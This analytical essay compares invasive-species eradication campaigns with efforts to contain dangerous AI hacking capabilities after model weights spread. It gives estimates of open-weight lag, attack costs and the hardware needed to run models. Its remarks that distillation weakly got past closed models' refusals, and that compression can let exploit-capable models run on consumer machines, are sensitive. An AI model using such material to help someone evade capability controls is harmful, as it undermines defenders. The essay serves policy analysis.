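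*Progress toward environmental weed eradication in New Zealand* ranks the ability to stop a species from coming back above both size and seed life. The big collections of eradication campaigns can hardly test this. Tobin and colleagues, following international practice, generally accepted a pest as eradicated after two to three generations without a detection, and could count a later reappearance as a new invasion. A pest that is eradicated, returns and is eradicated again can therefore count as two successes. This way of counting is reasonable for evaluating crews and their methods, but it is little help in judging how long the benefit lasts, which matters most when other developers can build the same AI capability again.

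### What eradication costs

Cost records are poor. Pluess and colleagues found spending figures for only 35% of their 136 campaigns and labour figures for 15%, so they left both out of the analysis. Tobin and colleagues had usable cost data for 141 of their 672 programmes.

For mammals and land plants, the cost of removal per hectare falls by about 10% each time the area doubles. This holds roughly for areas ranging from small weed patches to an English region. The total cost still rises, by a factor of about 1.8 when the area doubles and about seven when it grows tenfold.

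The cost of insect programmes rises more slowly with area. In Tobin and colleagues' data, doubling the area adds only about a third to the total cost. Their fitted line gives about $0.6m for one square kilometre, $3.8m for 100 and $26m for 10,000, in 2005 dollars. Area explains only about half of the variation in cost. Treatment costs may also rise faster with area than the fitted line does, because Tobin and colleagues measured size by the treated area or the area under quarantine, whichever was larger, and restricting movement across a square kilometre probably costs much less than treating it.

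Failed programmes cost about as much as successful ones of the same size, so the average cost of one successful eradication is the cost of a campaign divided by its chance of success. Suppose the area doubles and the chance of success falls from two thirds to one third, roughly the rates below and above 4,905 hectares. A campaign then costs 1.8 times as much, which makes the average cost per success 3.6 times as high.

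Most spending on invasive species goes to invasions that have already happened. Cuthbert, Diagne and colleagues (2022), in *Biological invasion costs reveal insufficient proactive management worldwide*, used InvaCost, a database of the reported costs of invasive species, to compare spending since 1960. They counted $2.8bn spent before invasion and $72.7bn afterwards. They also estimated that delays in management had added about $1.2 trillion to the cost of invasions, compared with acting immediately.

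Judging by these totals, governments seem to start late, but the totals don't measure how much more prevention would be worth paying for. Keeping a species out may be cheap, whereas controlling an established one can go on for decades. The $1.2 trillion figure comes from a comparison with a hypothetical scenario in which everyone acted immediately.

The returns quoted earlier from the *Eastern Region Pest Animal Strategy 2020 2030*, which are 100 to 1 for prevention but only 1–5 to 1 for protection, have a similar weakness. A book from CSIRO Publishing prints an invasion curve with returns on investment, but it credits the Victorian government, so it is probably not independent support. Such ratios can't be calculated from any of the campaign collections, because the collections lack most of the costs and don't estimate the damage that eradication prevented. Even if the 25 to 1 return given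 for eradication were right on average, a campaign with half the average chance of success and the same cost would return only about 12 to 1.

### Biases in the record

These success rates cover only campaigns that managers chose to start. Most invasions never get one, and managers are more likely to try when eradication looks feasible. If they tried to eradicate every infestation of a given size, their success rate would probably be lower than the recorded one. They are probably most selective about large infestations, where failure is expensive, so success may actually fall faster with size than the recorded rates do.

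In the collection of 173 campaigns, international campaigns in man-made habitats in Europe and the Americas succeeded more often than regional or national ones, although they covered more ground. Pluess and colleagues suggest that countries cooperate mainly against high-priority pests and that these campaigns probably get more money and commitment. They could not check this because they had only 11 international campaigns and no reliable funding data.

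The treatment of unfinished campaigns biases the results in the opposite direction. Both Pluess analyses counted every campaign still running in December 2009 as a failure. Large infestations generally take longer to clear, so more of them will be unfinished on any given date, which makes size appear to reduce the chance of success more than it does. The Californian figures have the same problem, because every campaign in which the department had not achieved eradication was still under way.

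Tobin and colleagues left out the 167 programmes in GERDA that were unfinished or had unknown outcomes, which gives a success rate of 78%. Counting them all as failures would have given 59%.

The choice of organisms makes an even larger difference. Pluess and colleagues compare their own 49% success rate with a 90% rate from a database of attempts to remove vertebrates from islands (784 successes and 88 failures). They also cite a 13% success rate for weeds in the Galápagos. An overall average for eradication would therefore depend mostly on the mix of organisms in the sample.

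Tobin and colleagues also say that failed programmes are less likely to be reported than successful ones. Haubrock and colleagues made the same criticism of the whole field in *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins* (November 2026). Their more basic objection is that researchers rarely compare management with doing nothing. Most introduced species never establish themselves, so some small, recent infestations would probably have died out without a campaign. Counting these as successes may inflate the success rates for the smallest infestations.

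Haubrock and colleagues want managers to choose their measures of success in advance, compare treated sites with untreated ones and publish their failures in a standard form. They apply the same principles to official lists of species that might arrive next. Governments tend to call such a list a success when someone detects the arrival of a listed species, but detection prevents damage only if somebody can then act. Tests that find a dangerous capability in an AI model have the same limitation.

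### What carries over to AI

The order of the strategies applies fairly well to AI. How campaigns were selected and how unfinished ones were counted bias the results in opposite directions, but weeds, plant diseases and insects all became harder to eradicate as they spread. The reasons also apply to AI. Veitch and Clout list the standard conditions for eradication, which include putting the entire population at risk, removing individuals faster than they reproduce and preventing their return. A developer that holds the only copies of a model can easily meet the first two. Once anyone can download the weights, nobody can meet either, and whether the capability returns depends on what other developers do.

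Greenhouses are probably the closest biological match for a single developer, because one owner controls the whole site. But Pluess and colleagues think greenhouse campaigns succeed partly because growers badly want to save their crops from the pest. An AI developer has similar control but nearly the opposite incentive, since the capability may be what its customers pay for. The 91.7% success rate is therefore some evidence of what a developer could do, but little evidence of what it will choose to do.

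Speed also matters when responding to a dangerous AI capability, although the evidence is more mixed. The 11-month limit does not apply to AI, because open models are only 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking, and a response that took 11 months would probably come too late. The result for movement bans suggests that an early response should include stopping further copying as well as deleting known copies.

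No number of copies corresponds to the thresholds of 1,000 and 4,905 hectares, and even for pests the limits change as tools improve. When Veitch and Clout's book appeared, New Zealand was clearing Norway rats from islands of up to 11,000 hectares, more than a thousand times larger than the islands where it had first managed this about 40 years earlier. A new way of tracing copies could similarly change the limits for AI, but only if it also found copies on disconnected drives.

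Detectability is probably the least encouraging point of comparison with insects. Copies of weights on private machines are hard to find, more like beetles inside wood than moths that fly to a scented trap, so even a small number of holders could be a poor target for eradication. The success rate is also likely to fall more steeply as copies multiply than it does in the insect data, where the decline is gentle, because copies have no Allee effect, the tendency of very small populations to die out on their own.

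## Four invasions in which the strategy had to change

Collections of past campaigns show that eradication fails more often as an infestation grows, but they don't show how managers discovered that a strategy had failed or what they tried next. The histories of two insects, a seaweed and a tree are more useful for answering those questions.

### Spongy moth: one insect, three strategies

In 1868 or 1869, spongy moths (then called gypsy moths) escaped from the home of Étienne Léopold Trouvelot, an amateur naturalist near Boston. According to *Eradication and containment of non-native forest insects* (Liebhold and Kean, 2018), people first noticed an outbreak in 1880, in Trouvelot's neighbourhood. Massachusetts then tried to eradicate the moth, possibly the first such attempt against any insect. Workers scraped egg masses off trees, burned infested woodland and sprayed primitive insecticides,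 but the state gave up in 1900.

Liebhold and Kean attribute the failure to poor tools for detection and treatment. Scientists already knew that female moths attract males by scent, and they had a sticky trap baited with a live female, but the campaign made little use of it to locate the moths. Chemists couldn't yet synthesize the scent, though that may not have been decisive, because New Zealand later eradicated a related moth using traps baited with live females from a laboratory. However, New Zealand also had a much better spray and could release sterile males.

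Since the 1970s, artificial scents have made new colonies of many insects easy to find. People still carry spongy moth eggs out of the infested north-east every year, often on household goods, and colonies turn up as far away as the Pacific coast. Federal and state agencies set about 100,000 scented traps a year in uninfested areas. If a trap catches moths, they add more traps the next year to see whether the colony has survived and how far it reaches. They usually treat the colony in the third year, mostly by spraying bacteria that kill the caterpillars. Between 1890 and 2016, 109 campaigns against the moth in the United States and Canada succeeded, 10 failed, and 8 had unknown outcomes.

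Waiting until the third year works because an isolated colony usually stays small for that long, and some colonies die out without treatment through the Allee effect.

The moth remains established in the north-east. A programme called Slow the Spread has been fully in place since 1999 in a band 100 km wide along the edge of that area. Crews use traps about 3 km apart to find colonies forming ahead of the main population, then treat them mainly with an artificial scent that disrupts mating. The programme has more than halved the speed of spread for about $10m a year, and Liebhold and Kean report that delaying damage and control costs justifies the expense. The United States now eradicates the moth far from the infested area, contains it at the edge, and does neither inside the infested area.

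### Emerald ash borer: a barrier behind the front

The emerald ash borer, an Asian beetle that kills healthy ash trees, probably established itself near Detroit in the early 1990s. Nobody discovered it there until 2002. By then it had spread so widely that officials soon gave up on eradicating it and turned to containment.

In 2004, crews tried to stop the emerald ash borer by felling every ash tree in a band 10 km wide just east of Windsor, Ontario. The band ran from Lake Erie to Lake St Clair, so the beetle couldn't easily go round it. Infested trees turned up on the far side anyway, probably because the beetle had reached them before the felling. In late 2005 the Canadian Food Inspection Agency removed about 50,000 ash trees around an outlying colony near Chatham, but this also failed. Of 27 eradication attempts in Canada and the United States between 2003 and 2005, only one succeeded.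 This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attempts were all against the same invasion, within three years and with the same poor tools.

No known scent draws the beetle into traps from a long distance, so surveyors mostly look for dying trees. By the time they find some, the beetle has typically been in the area for at least three to five years. If it advanced 12 km a year, it would by then be 36 to 60 km beyond the known edge of its range, and a 10 km barrier at that edge would be far behind the actual edge.

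The US government tried to contain the emerald ash borer, a beetle, with a quarantine that restricted shipments of ash wood and nursery trees out of infested areas. The quarantine grew from 13 Michigan counties in 2003 to more than 1,100 counties by 2018, over a quarter of the land area of the 48 contiguous states, and the government had never released any area from it. It ended on 14 January 2021 because it had failed to prevent the beetle's spread, according to *Removal of Emerald Ash Borer Domestic Quarantine Regulations* (2020), by the federal Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS).

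The quarantine was weak from the start. Nurseries had already shipped infested trees to new housing developments across the Midwest, where a better trap developed in 2007 revealed many old infestations. The rules also applied only to commercial shipments between states, so they didn't cover campers' firewood, movement within a state or the beetle's own flight, which can reach 20 km in a day. APHIS told Congress as early as 2012 that it lacked effective tools, and it kept the quarantine going for more than eight more years.

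APHIS's main evidence, the growth of the quarantined area, shows that the quarantine didn't stop the beetle, but not how much it slowed the spread. One member of the public raised roughly this point, and APHIS replied that it didn't need to know every effect of the programme to see that the programme had failed. People in western states had a better case for keeping the rules. The treeless plains and the Rocky Mountains stood between them and the infested area, so a ban on moving ash could still have delayed the beetle's arrival by years. APHIS accepted that the beetle might reach the West sooner without the federal rules, but couldn't estimate how much sooner.

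Part of the money went to four species of tiny wasp that breed inside the beetle. The wasps need the beetle to survive, so managers can't release them before it arrives. Their most promising results have been in protecting young ash trees that regrow after an infestation, which is impact reduction on the invasion curve.

### Caulerpa: the same seaweed found early and late

*Caulerpa taxifolia* is a tropical seaweed that is popular in aquariums and can grow from a tiny broken piece. In 1984, an employee of the Oceanographic Museum of Monaco saw about one square metre of it growing in the sea below the building. By 1989 it covered more than a hectare, according to the California Water Boards' *Killer Algae*.

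Meinesz and Hesse recount in *Introduction et invasion de l'algue tropicale Caulerpa taxifolia en Méditerranée nord-occidentale* that specialists at the University of Nice heard about the seaweed only in 1989, from the museum's divers. The specialists asked diving clubs to look out for it. In the summer of 1990, reports came from Cap Martin, 3 km away, where divers had been seeing the seaweed since 1987, and from near Toulon, 150 km away. One diver could probably have removed the whole patch in an afternoon in 1984, but nobody who might have acted knew about the invasion until years after several people had detected it.

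Later attempts to control the seaweed, some involving the French and Spanish navies, failed because there was no overall strategy, according to Times Higher Education's *Green menance in a sea of red tape*. The seaweed came back in cleared areas and eventually affected more than 17,000 hectares in seven countries.

Divers found the same strain in Agua Hedionda Lagoon, near San Diego, California, on 12 June 2000. They were surveying eelgrass for a power plant, and their leader realised that the seaweed didn't belong there. The Mediterranean invasion had already made it notorious, and it had been on the federal list of noxious weeds since 1999. Treatment began 17 days after the discovery, according to Anderson in *California’s reaction to Caulerpa taxifolia*. An official at the regional water board had the idea of handling the seaweed like an oil spill, which released $100,000 of emergency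 money almost at once.

Woodfield and Merkel (2006), in *Eradication and Surveillance of Caulerpa taxifolia within Agua Hedionda Lagoon, Carlsbad, California*, estimate that the seaweed covered 1,047 square metres of the lagoon, about a tenth of a hectare, when it was discovered. Some scientists wanted to study the seaweed before trying to kill it. Divers covered the plants with plastic sheets and put chlorine underneath, and did the same at a second site, Huntington Harbour, a few weeks later. Of 11 experts who reviewed the campaign, 6 gave it less than a 50% chance of success. Divers found the last plant on 11 September 2002.

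The hard part was confirming that no plants remained. Supervisors hid plastic plants in the lagoon, and divers found between 30% and 80% of them on a single pass, depending mainly on how clear the water was. If each survey has an independent 50% chance of finding a given small plant, that plant has a 1 in 128 chance of escaping seven surveys. Woodfield and Merkel used a fuller version of this reasoning to put the certainty of eradication at 97.7% under the worst conditions and 99.9% under average ones.

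These percentages are probably too high, because a buried fragment missed by one survey is likely to be missed by the next. At Port-Cros, a French national park, experienced divers dug out a small colony in 2009 and removed some regrowth in 2010. Three further surveys found nothing, but in October 2012 about ten new shoots appeared on exactly the same spot, probably from pieces deep in the seabed (Barcelo, Cottalorda and colleagues, *Deux décennies d’amélioration des techniques de recherche et de contrôle*, 2013). California waited longer, though, and had more than three years of clear surveys before a joint agency news release, *Caulerpa Taxifolia Eradication* (2006), announced success.

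The eradication at Agua Hedionda had cost $3.34m by the end of 2005, not counting the agencies' own contributions. Merkel & Associates' *Caulerpa taxifolia Eradication and Surveillance at Agua Hedionda Lagoon* (2004) gives $1.1m for the first year and $0.8m for the second, when divers found the last plant. The remaining $1.4m or so, over 40% of the total, was spent mainly on confirming that nothing was left. NEMESIS's *Species Regional Summary*, an entry in a database of marine invasions, puts the cost for both Californian sites at $7.6m.

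Clearing Agua Hedionda cost about $3,200 for each square metre infested at the start. Even at a hundredth of that price, clearing 17,000 hectares of the Mediterranean would cost more than $5bn.

How much damage California avoided is less clear. According to NEMESIS, the seaweed was unlikely to spread widely on the open coast. In the Mediterranean it later declined without being eradicated across the region. Montefalcone, Morri and colleagues (2015), in *A tale of two invaders*, found that it occupied about 8,600 hectares off the Italian region of Liguria in the late 1990s and no more than 150 hectares by 2009–2013. Meanwhile, a related seaweed that had caused less concern spread to about 12,500 hectares. Removing the Californian plants was still reasonable in 2000, when scientists feared sixfold growth every year and nobody could have known about the decline.

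A close relative of the seaweed later appeared at Newport. The *Newport Caulerpa Rapid Response Eradication Plan* (2021) set out how to deal with it. The plan came from SCCAT, the coalition of agencies and local groups that had run the first campaign.

### Miconia: choosing what to save

Miconia is a tropical American tree that shades out native forest. It was planted as an ornamental at Hana, on the Hawaiian island of Maui, in the early 1970s. The tree can produce seed after four years, but people took about 20 years to recognise it as a major invader of the East Maui watershed. Volunteers removed 9,320 plants in their first effort, in 1991. By 2016, crews had removed more than 1.5 million.

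Leary, Mahnken and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Life-History Traits of Miconia (Miconia calvescens) through Management*, describe how funding fell below what was needed to eradicate miconia, an invasive tree. In 2012 managers switched to containment, shooting herbicide projectiles from helicopters at outlying trees. Funding kept falling, and containing miconia over the whole area became unrealistic too.

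Leary and colleagues modelled what it takes to clear the offspring of one outlying tree. In their model, this depends on the share of young plants that crews find and kill each year.

| Share removed each year | Result | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| 69.5% | The population grows | Endless |
| 69.6% | The population holds steady | Endless |
| 69.7% | Eradication after 80 years | 255 hours |
| 71.7% | Eradication after 24 years | 30 hours |
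| 99.9% | Eradication after 24 years | 161 hours |

No crew could control its success rate this precisely, so managers should aim well above the threshold. The extra flying time is a small loss compared with the decades that falling slightly short can waste. The herbicide almost always works, so the removal rate depends mostly on how well crews can find the plants.

About 99% of young plants grow within 549 metres of the parent tree, and the rest within 1,636 metres. In the model, searching for that last 1% took 88% of the effort, because the ring between those two distances makes up about 89% of the area.

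The team then looked for an area that managers could still protect and chose 20,863 hectares of the upper watershed, which has denser native vegetation and lies above the irrigation system's intakes. They found that 27% of the helicopter effort from 2012 to 2016 had produced 87% of the protection for this area. Each dollar spent inside the area avoided about $184 of future control costs there, compared with $27 for a dollar spent in the next zone out and $3 in the outermost zone, where about half of the operations had taken place.

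Work inside the priority area was bound to score well, since the analysis counted only benefits to that area. The dollar figures also assume that every young plant killed would otherwise have matured and that managers would have paid to clear its offspring, so the figures are better for ranking places than for predicting returns. But they still show that a campaign with too little money to contain an invader can protect much more by concentrating on its highest-priority areas.

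Port-Cros made a similar choice at sea. Its divers have searched for the seaweed every year since 1992 and kept it under control in the park's waters, although Barcelo and colleagues think this is feasible only for infestations of up to a few hundred square metres. This kind of protection also needs constant work. Leary and colleagues warn that trees on Maui left to multiply outside the priority area will eventually spread into it.

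### When spread outruns detection

| Invasion | Arrival | When people able to act knew | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spongy moth, Massachusetts | 1868 or 1869 | 1880 | The state abandoned eradication in 1900 |
| Emerald ash borer, Detroit | Early 1990s | 2002 | Barriers failed, and the quarantine ended in 2021 |
| Caulerpa, Monaco | 1984 | 1989 | More than 17,000 hectares affected, then a decline |
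| Caulerpa, California | Probably by 1996 | 2000 | Officials declared success in 2006 |
| Miconia, East Maui | Early 1970s | About 1991 | Managers gave up eradication in 2012 |

A strategy fails when the species starts new colonies faster than managers can find and remove them. Spongy moths start new colonies every year, but traps usually reveal them in time. Each ash borer colony had years to produce others before anyone saw it. The length of the delay doesn't explain these outcomes by itself. California's seaweed probably grew unnoticed for at least four years, almost as long as Monaco's, but it had covered only a tenth of a hectare in an enclosed lagoon. Monaco's had covered ten times as much and already reached other parts of the coast.

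A slow search can be enough if the pest doesn't move far. Chicago and Toronto each eradicated the Asian longhorned beetle in about ten years without a strong scent lure. Inspectors looked for the holes adults leave in trunks, and crews removed or treated every tree within a fixed distance of an infested one. The beetle has been much harder to eradicate in Massachusetts and Ohio, where it went unnoticed for years in continuous forest.

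Some strategies fail for reasons unrelated to detection. In 2007 California began an aerial campaign against the light brown apple moth around San Francisco. Because so many people lived there, the state used a scent that disrupts the moth's mating. Many residents believed the aircraft were spraying something toxic, and the outcry led the state to abandon eradication. On Maui, a bigger budget might have kept eradication going for longer.

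These four cases were chosen because they are instructive, so they can't show how often a strategy fails or at what size of invasion, and famous invasions are probably more dramatic than typical ones. They also can't isolate a cause. For example, spongy moth campaigns improved when scented traps arrived, but the sprays improved too. The large database of past campaigns makes it more credible that the traps helped, because insects that were easy to detect had much better odds of being eradicated.

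Detection matters at two points for a dangerous AI capability. Before release, a developer can test a model for the capability while it still has the only copy, but its testers need to know what to look for, as the divers who found the invasive seaweed in California did. After release, someone would have to find the copies. Taking the weights off a download site doesn't remove the copies people already have, just as the ash-free band at Windsor didn't stop the beetles that were already past it. People may discover the capability only after the weights have been open for months, for example because later training brings it out. The developer is then in roughly the position of officials in Detroit in 2002, who identified the emerald ash borer after it had been spreading for years.

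## How quickly AI capabilities reach open weights and home computers

AI capabilities spread much faster than the emerald ash borer did. By most estimates from 2025 and 2026, open models take three to ten months to match closed ones. The wait until the same ability runs on a home computer is harder to estimate, but is probably between six months and two years.

### Measuring the lag

Analysts measure the lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as well as an open model on a test, then counting the time between the two releases. In June 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) released GLM-5.2 with open weights. On a set of short hacking tasks run by AISI, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Clark (2026) gives the lag as 4.3 months in *Import AI 465*.

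A different test would have given a different answer. When AISI had the models attack a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which makes the lag almost seven months. On a popular index of general ability it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

All three figures are backward-looking, because they give the age of the closed models that GLM-5.2 had caught up with. A defender also wants to know when open models will match today's best closed model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post by scaling01 (2026), estimated both lags for general ability. By the backward-looking measure, Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The post forecast that Chinese developers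 would need longer to match Claude Mythos Preview, 6.6 to 12.5 months from April 2026, because that model was so far above the others. The forecast depends on an estimated score for Mythos Preview, but the forward-looking lag will generally be longer whenever the best closed model has just improved sharply.

The lag also measures reinvention, not the copying of files, since Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 itself.

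### The estimates and why they differ

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score for general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It has built a similar index for hacking from about fifteen benchmarks. In October 2026, Epoch placed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on the hacking index, as Barry describes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

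| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, averaged over January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months, or 7 points |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, averaged over January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished | 8 to 10 months |
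| AISI, tests during 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | General ability on one gaming graphics card | 6 to 12 months |

Epoch's estimate of a four-month lag is at the low end of what its data support. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch recalculates its index many times from random resamples of the test results. It counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of those recalculations. If Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would be six months. The gap in scores implies a similar lag. It is 8 points, and the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap is about seven months of progress.

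The difference between public and private benchmarks is larger. Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test, or let the test's questions slip into the training data, and open-model developers seem to do more of this. Part of the difference may arise because people who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. Even so, the private figure is probably the better guide to unfamiliar real-world tasks, which nobody can practise for.

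AISI's hacking estimate comes from two kinds of test. The first has 70 short tasks, of which 18 suit a technical person with little security experience and 8 normally require an expert with at least ten years of it. Each model got five attempts at each task, and GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. The second is the simulated network, which has about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours of work for a human expert. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until about step 11 and then stalled. AISI trusts this result less because it has only a few such networks. None of the networks had active defenders.

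Open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attack on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker who waits five months for an open model may therefore be able to afford many more attempts, an advantage that the lag in months doesn't measure.

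Other broad estimates fall within the same range. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using other organisations' data, puts the lag in general ability at four to eight months. The lag also appears outside software, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

### Whether the lag is getting shorter

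The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks open models are catching up faster and faster. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three periods and use different benchmarks for each. The second period began in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, which an open model matched after 8.5 months. In the third, one open model passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and another passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each period.

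Three periods are weak support for that conclusion, especially since Cloutier and colleagues chose the models and benchmarks with hindsight. Doubleword's *Prediction*, a blog post from an AI company, averages the lag over 18 benchmarks and finds that it has stayed almost constant at just under five months. But in coding, open models went from 15 months behind to one or two, while on most other benchmarks they fell somewhat further behind. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has since grown.

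A general halving therefore looks unlikely. Hacking could still follow coding, since finding a flaw and writing a program to exploit it are largely programming. AISI's range did fall between 2025 and July 2026. Epoch's later figure of 6 to 7 months comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the lag has lengthened again.

### Why open models catch up

A developer that starts later can often reach the same level with much less computation. In Epoch's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, scores 148 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computation as GPT-5, though it calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. If the computation needed halves every 8.4 months, the rate given earlier, less than six months of progress should have saved only about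 40%. Either methods have improved much faster than that, the estimates are wrong, or Moonshot had other help.

Knowing what works is one thing that helps other companies catch up. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company makes an advance and the others work out the method and copy it. By mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models reason at length before answering. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which was built around that idea, and by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had an open reasoning model, R1.

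Distillation is a more disputed explanation. Anthropic has repeatedly traced attempts to distil its models to Chinese laboratories, and the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling them. scaling01 points out that Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on one general index since about autumn 2025, despite having less computing power. But this could have happened without distillation. It is easier to follow than to lead, the skills in that index are easy to train for, and the two companies that improved fastest may have been lucky.

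Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in general ability but far behind in hacking, which The Decoder treats as support for the distillation accusation against Moonshot. The gap may exist because closed models refuse many hacking requests, so a model trained on their answers would learn little about hacking. If so, these refusals were a weak obstacle, because GLM-5.3 had strong hacking skills only a month later. This doesn't show how much companies and governments have achieved by restricting distillation.

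Z.ai attributes every gain in GLM-5.3 to post-training, the further training that follows a model's basic training on text. The model has the same base as GLM-5.2, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), which quotes the announcement. A capability can therefore appear without another huge training run for outsiders to notice. Post-training still takes skill, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains the result mainly by Z.ai's experience working on this line of models since 2021. Many organisations could afford the computation but could not match that expertise.

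Better chips also help, though on home computers they seem to matter less than better models. The most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026. In that time, the score of the best open model it could run rose from 10 to 47 points on a general index, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026). Developers achieved nearly all of that gain by improving models and compressing them.

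### From open weights to a home computer

Downloading a model is much easier than running it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. In a common compressed format, each parameter takes about 0.54 bytes, so the weights alone need about 1,500 GB of memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost under $2,500 in August 2025, has 32 GB of memory. Kimi K3 would need almost 50 of these cards, which in practice means using servers. GLM-5.3 is much smaller, with 320 billion parameters, but would still need six cards.

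Epoch calculates that one RTX 5090 can run a model of about 40 billion parameters. This leaves about 9 GB of memory for other software and for about 8,000 tokens of text that the model is working on (a token is a word or part of a word). The weights take up the rest. At 20,000 tokens, which some models already use for a single answer, the text takes up so much memory that the limit drops to about 25 billion parameters. Programmers have ways to reduce how much space the text takes up, but a model working through a long attack has to keep a great deal of text in memory.

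Within these limits, Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models for a single gaming card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. It compared trends on four measures. The average lag was between 6.3 and 7.4 months on the three that mostly test knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on the fourth, where people vote for the answer they prefer. The practical lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to benchmarks. None of the four measures tests whether a model can break into a computer, and a good score on short questions is weak evidence that it can finish a 32-step attack.

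Epoch's published findings on open models up to the end of October 2026 don't include a newer estimate for gaming cards. Two rougher indications conflict. The laptop comparison suggests a short lag. The model on the laptop scored 47, only slightly below the 51 that GLM-5.2 reached a month later, if both scores come from comparable versions of the index. But a laptop with 128 GB of memory is expensive, and the model needed severe compression to fit.

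Ahmad Osman, who works on AI for private computers, forecasts in *The Desktop Frontier* (2026) that a single RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, or around the end of 2027. GLM-5.2 roughly matched the hacking skills of a closed model from February 2026. If the forecast is right, those skills will take nearly two years to get from a closed model to a gaming card, about twice the top of Epoch's range.

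### One capability from stage 1 to stage 5

AI's ability to build complete exploits without human help has already gone through four of the five stages. An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to take control of a system, and building one is usually harder than finding the flaw.

| Stage | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One developer | By 24 February 2026 | Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview |
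| 2. Supervised access | 7 April 2026 | Anthropic opened it to selected partners |
| 3. Several developers | Between 23 April and 9 July 2026 | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and then GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 4. Open weights | About the end of August 2026 | Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 |
| 5. Consumer hardware | Between late 2026 and early 2028 (estimate) | A comparable model runs on one gaming card |

Stage 3 has a range because it is unclear which OpenAI model first matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. GPT-5.5 may have been the first, given its jump in hacking ability that April. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, which tests exploit building.

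The date for stage 4 is firmer. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but at first gave it only to selected security partners. It released the weights after a two-week safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In Anthropic's tests, the model built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough that it could be chance. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that on a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 scored zero.

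Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had predicted that this would happen, published these results in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.3 was the open model most capable of hacking.

If Epoch's lag of 6 to 12 months holds, stage 5 would arrive between October 2026 and April 2027. Osman's forecast is for the weaker GLM-5.2, so a model like GLM-5.3 might reach a gaming card a few months later, in early 2028. The later half of the range seems more likely, because GLM-5.3 is eight times too large for the card and hacking takes longer sequences of steps than Epoch's tests. A few enthusiasts could run GLM-5.3 sooner by compressing it to two bits per parameter. The weights would then take about 80 GB and might fit on the most expensive laptops,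 but such severe compression could ruin the model's ability to build exploits.

The capability reached open weights less than five months after Anthropic announced it and about six months after its first known use inside the company. Measuring from release dates leaves out the time before release, which can be long. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Analysts can't measure the lag for a model that its developer never reveals.

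The average lag was a poor guide to how soon an open model would approach Mythos Preview at building exploits. Epoch found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. Adding the typical lag of six or seven months, one would expect open models to take 13 or 14 months to match it, until about mid-2027. GLM-5.3 nearly matched it at building exploits in less than five months. On Epoch's broader hacking index, though, GLM-5.3 was only where closed models had been in early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

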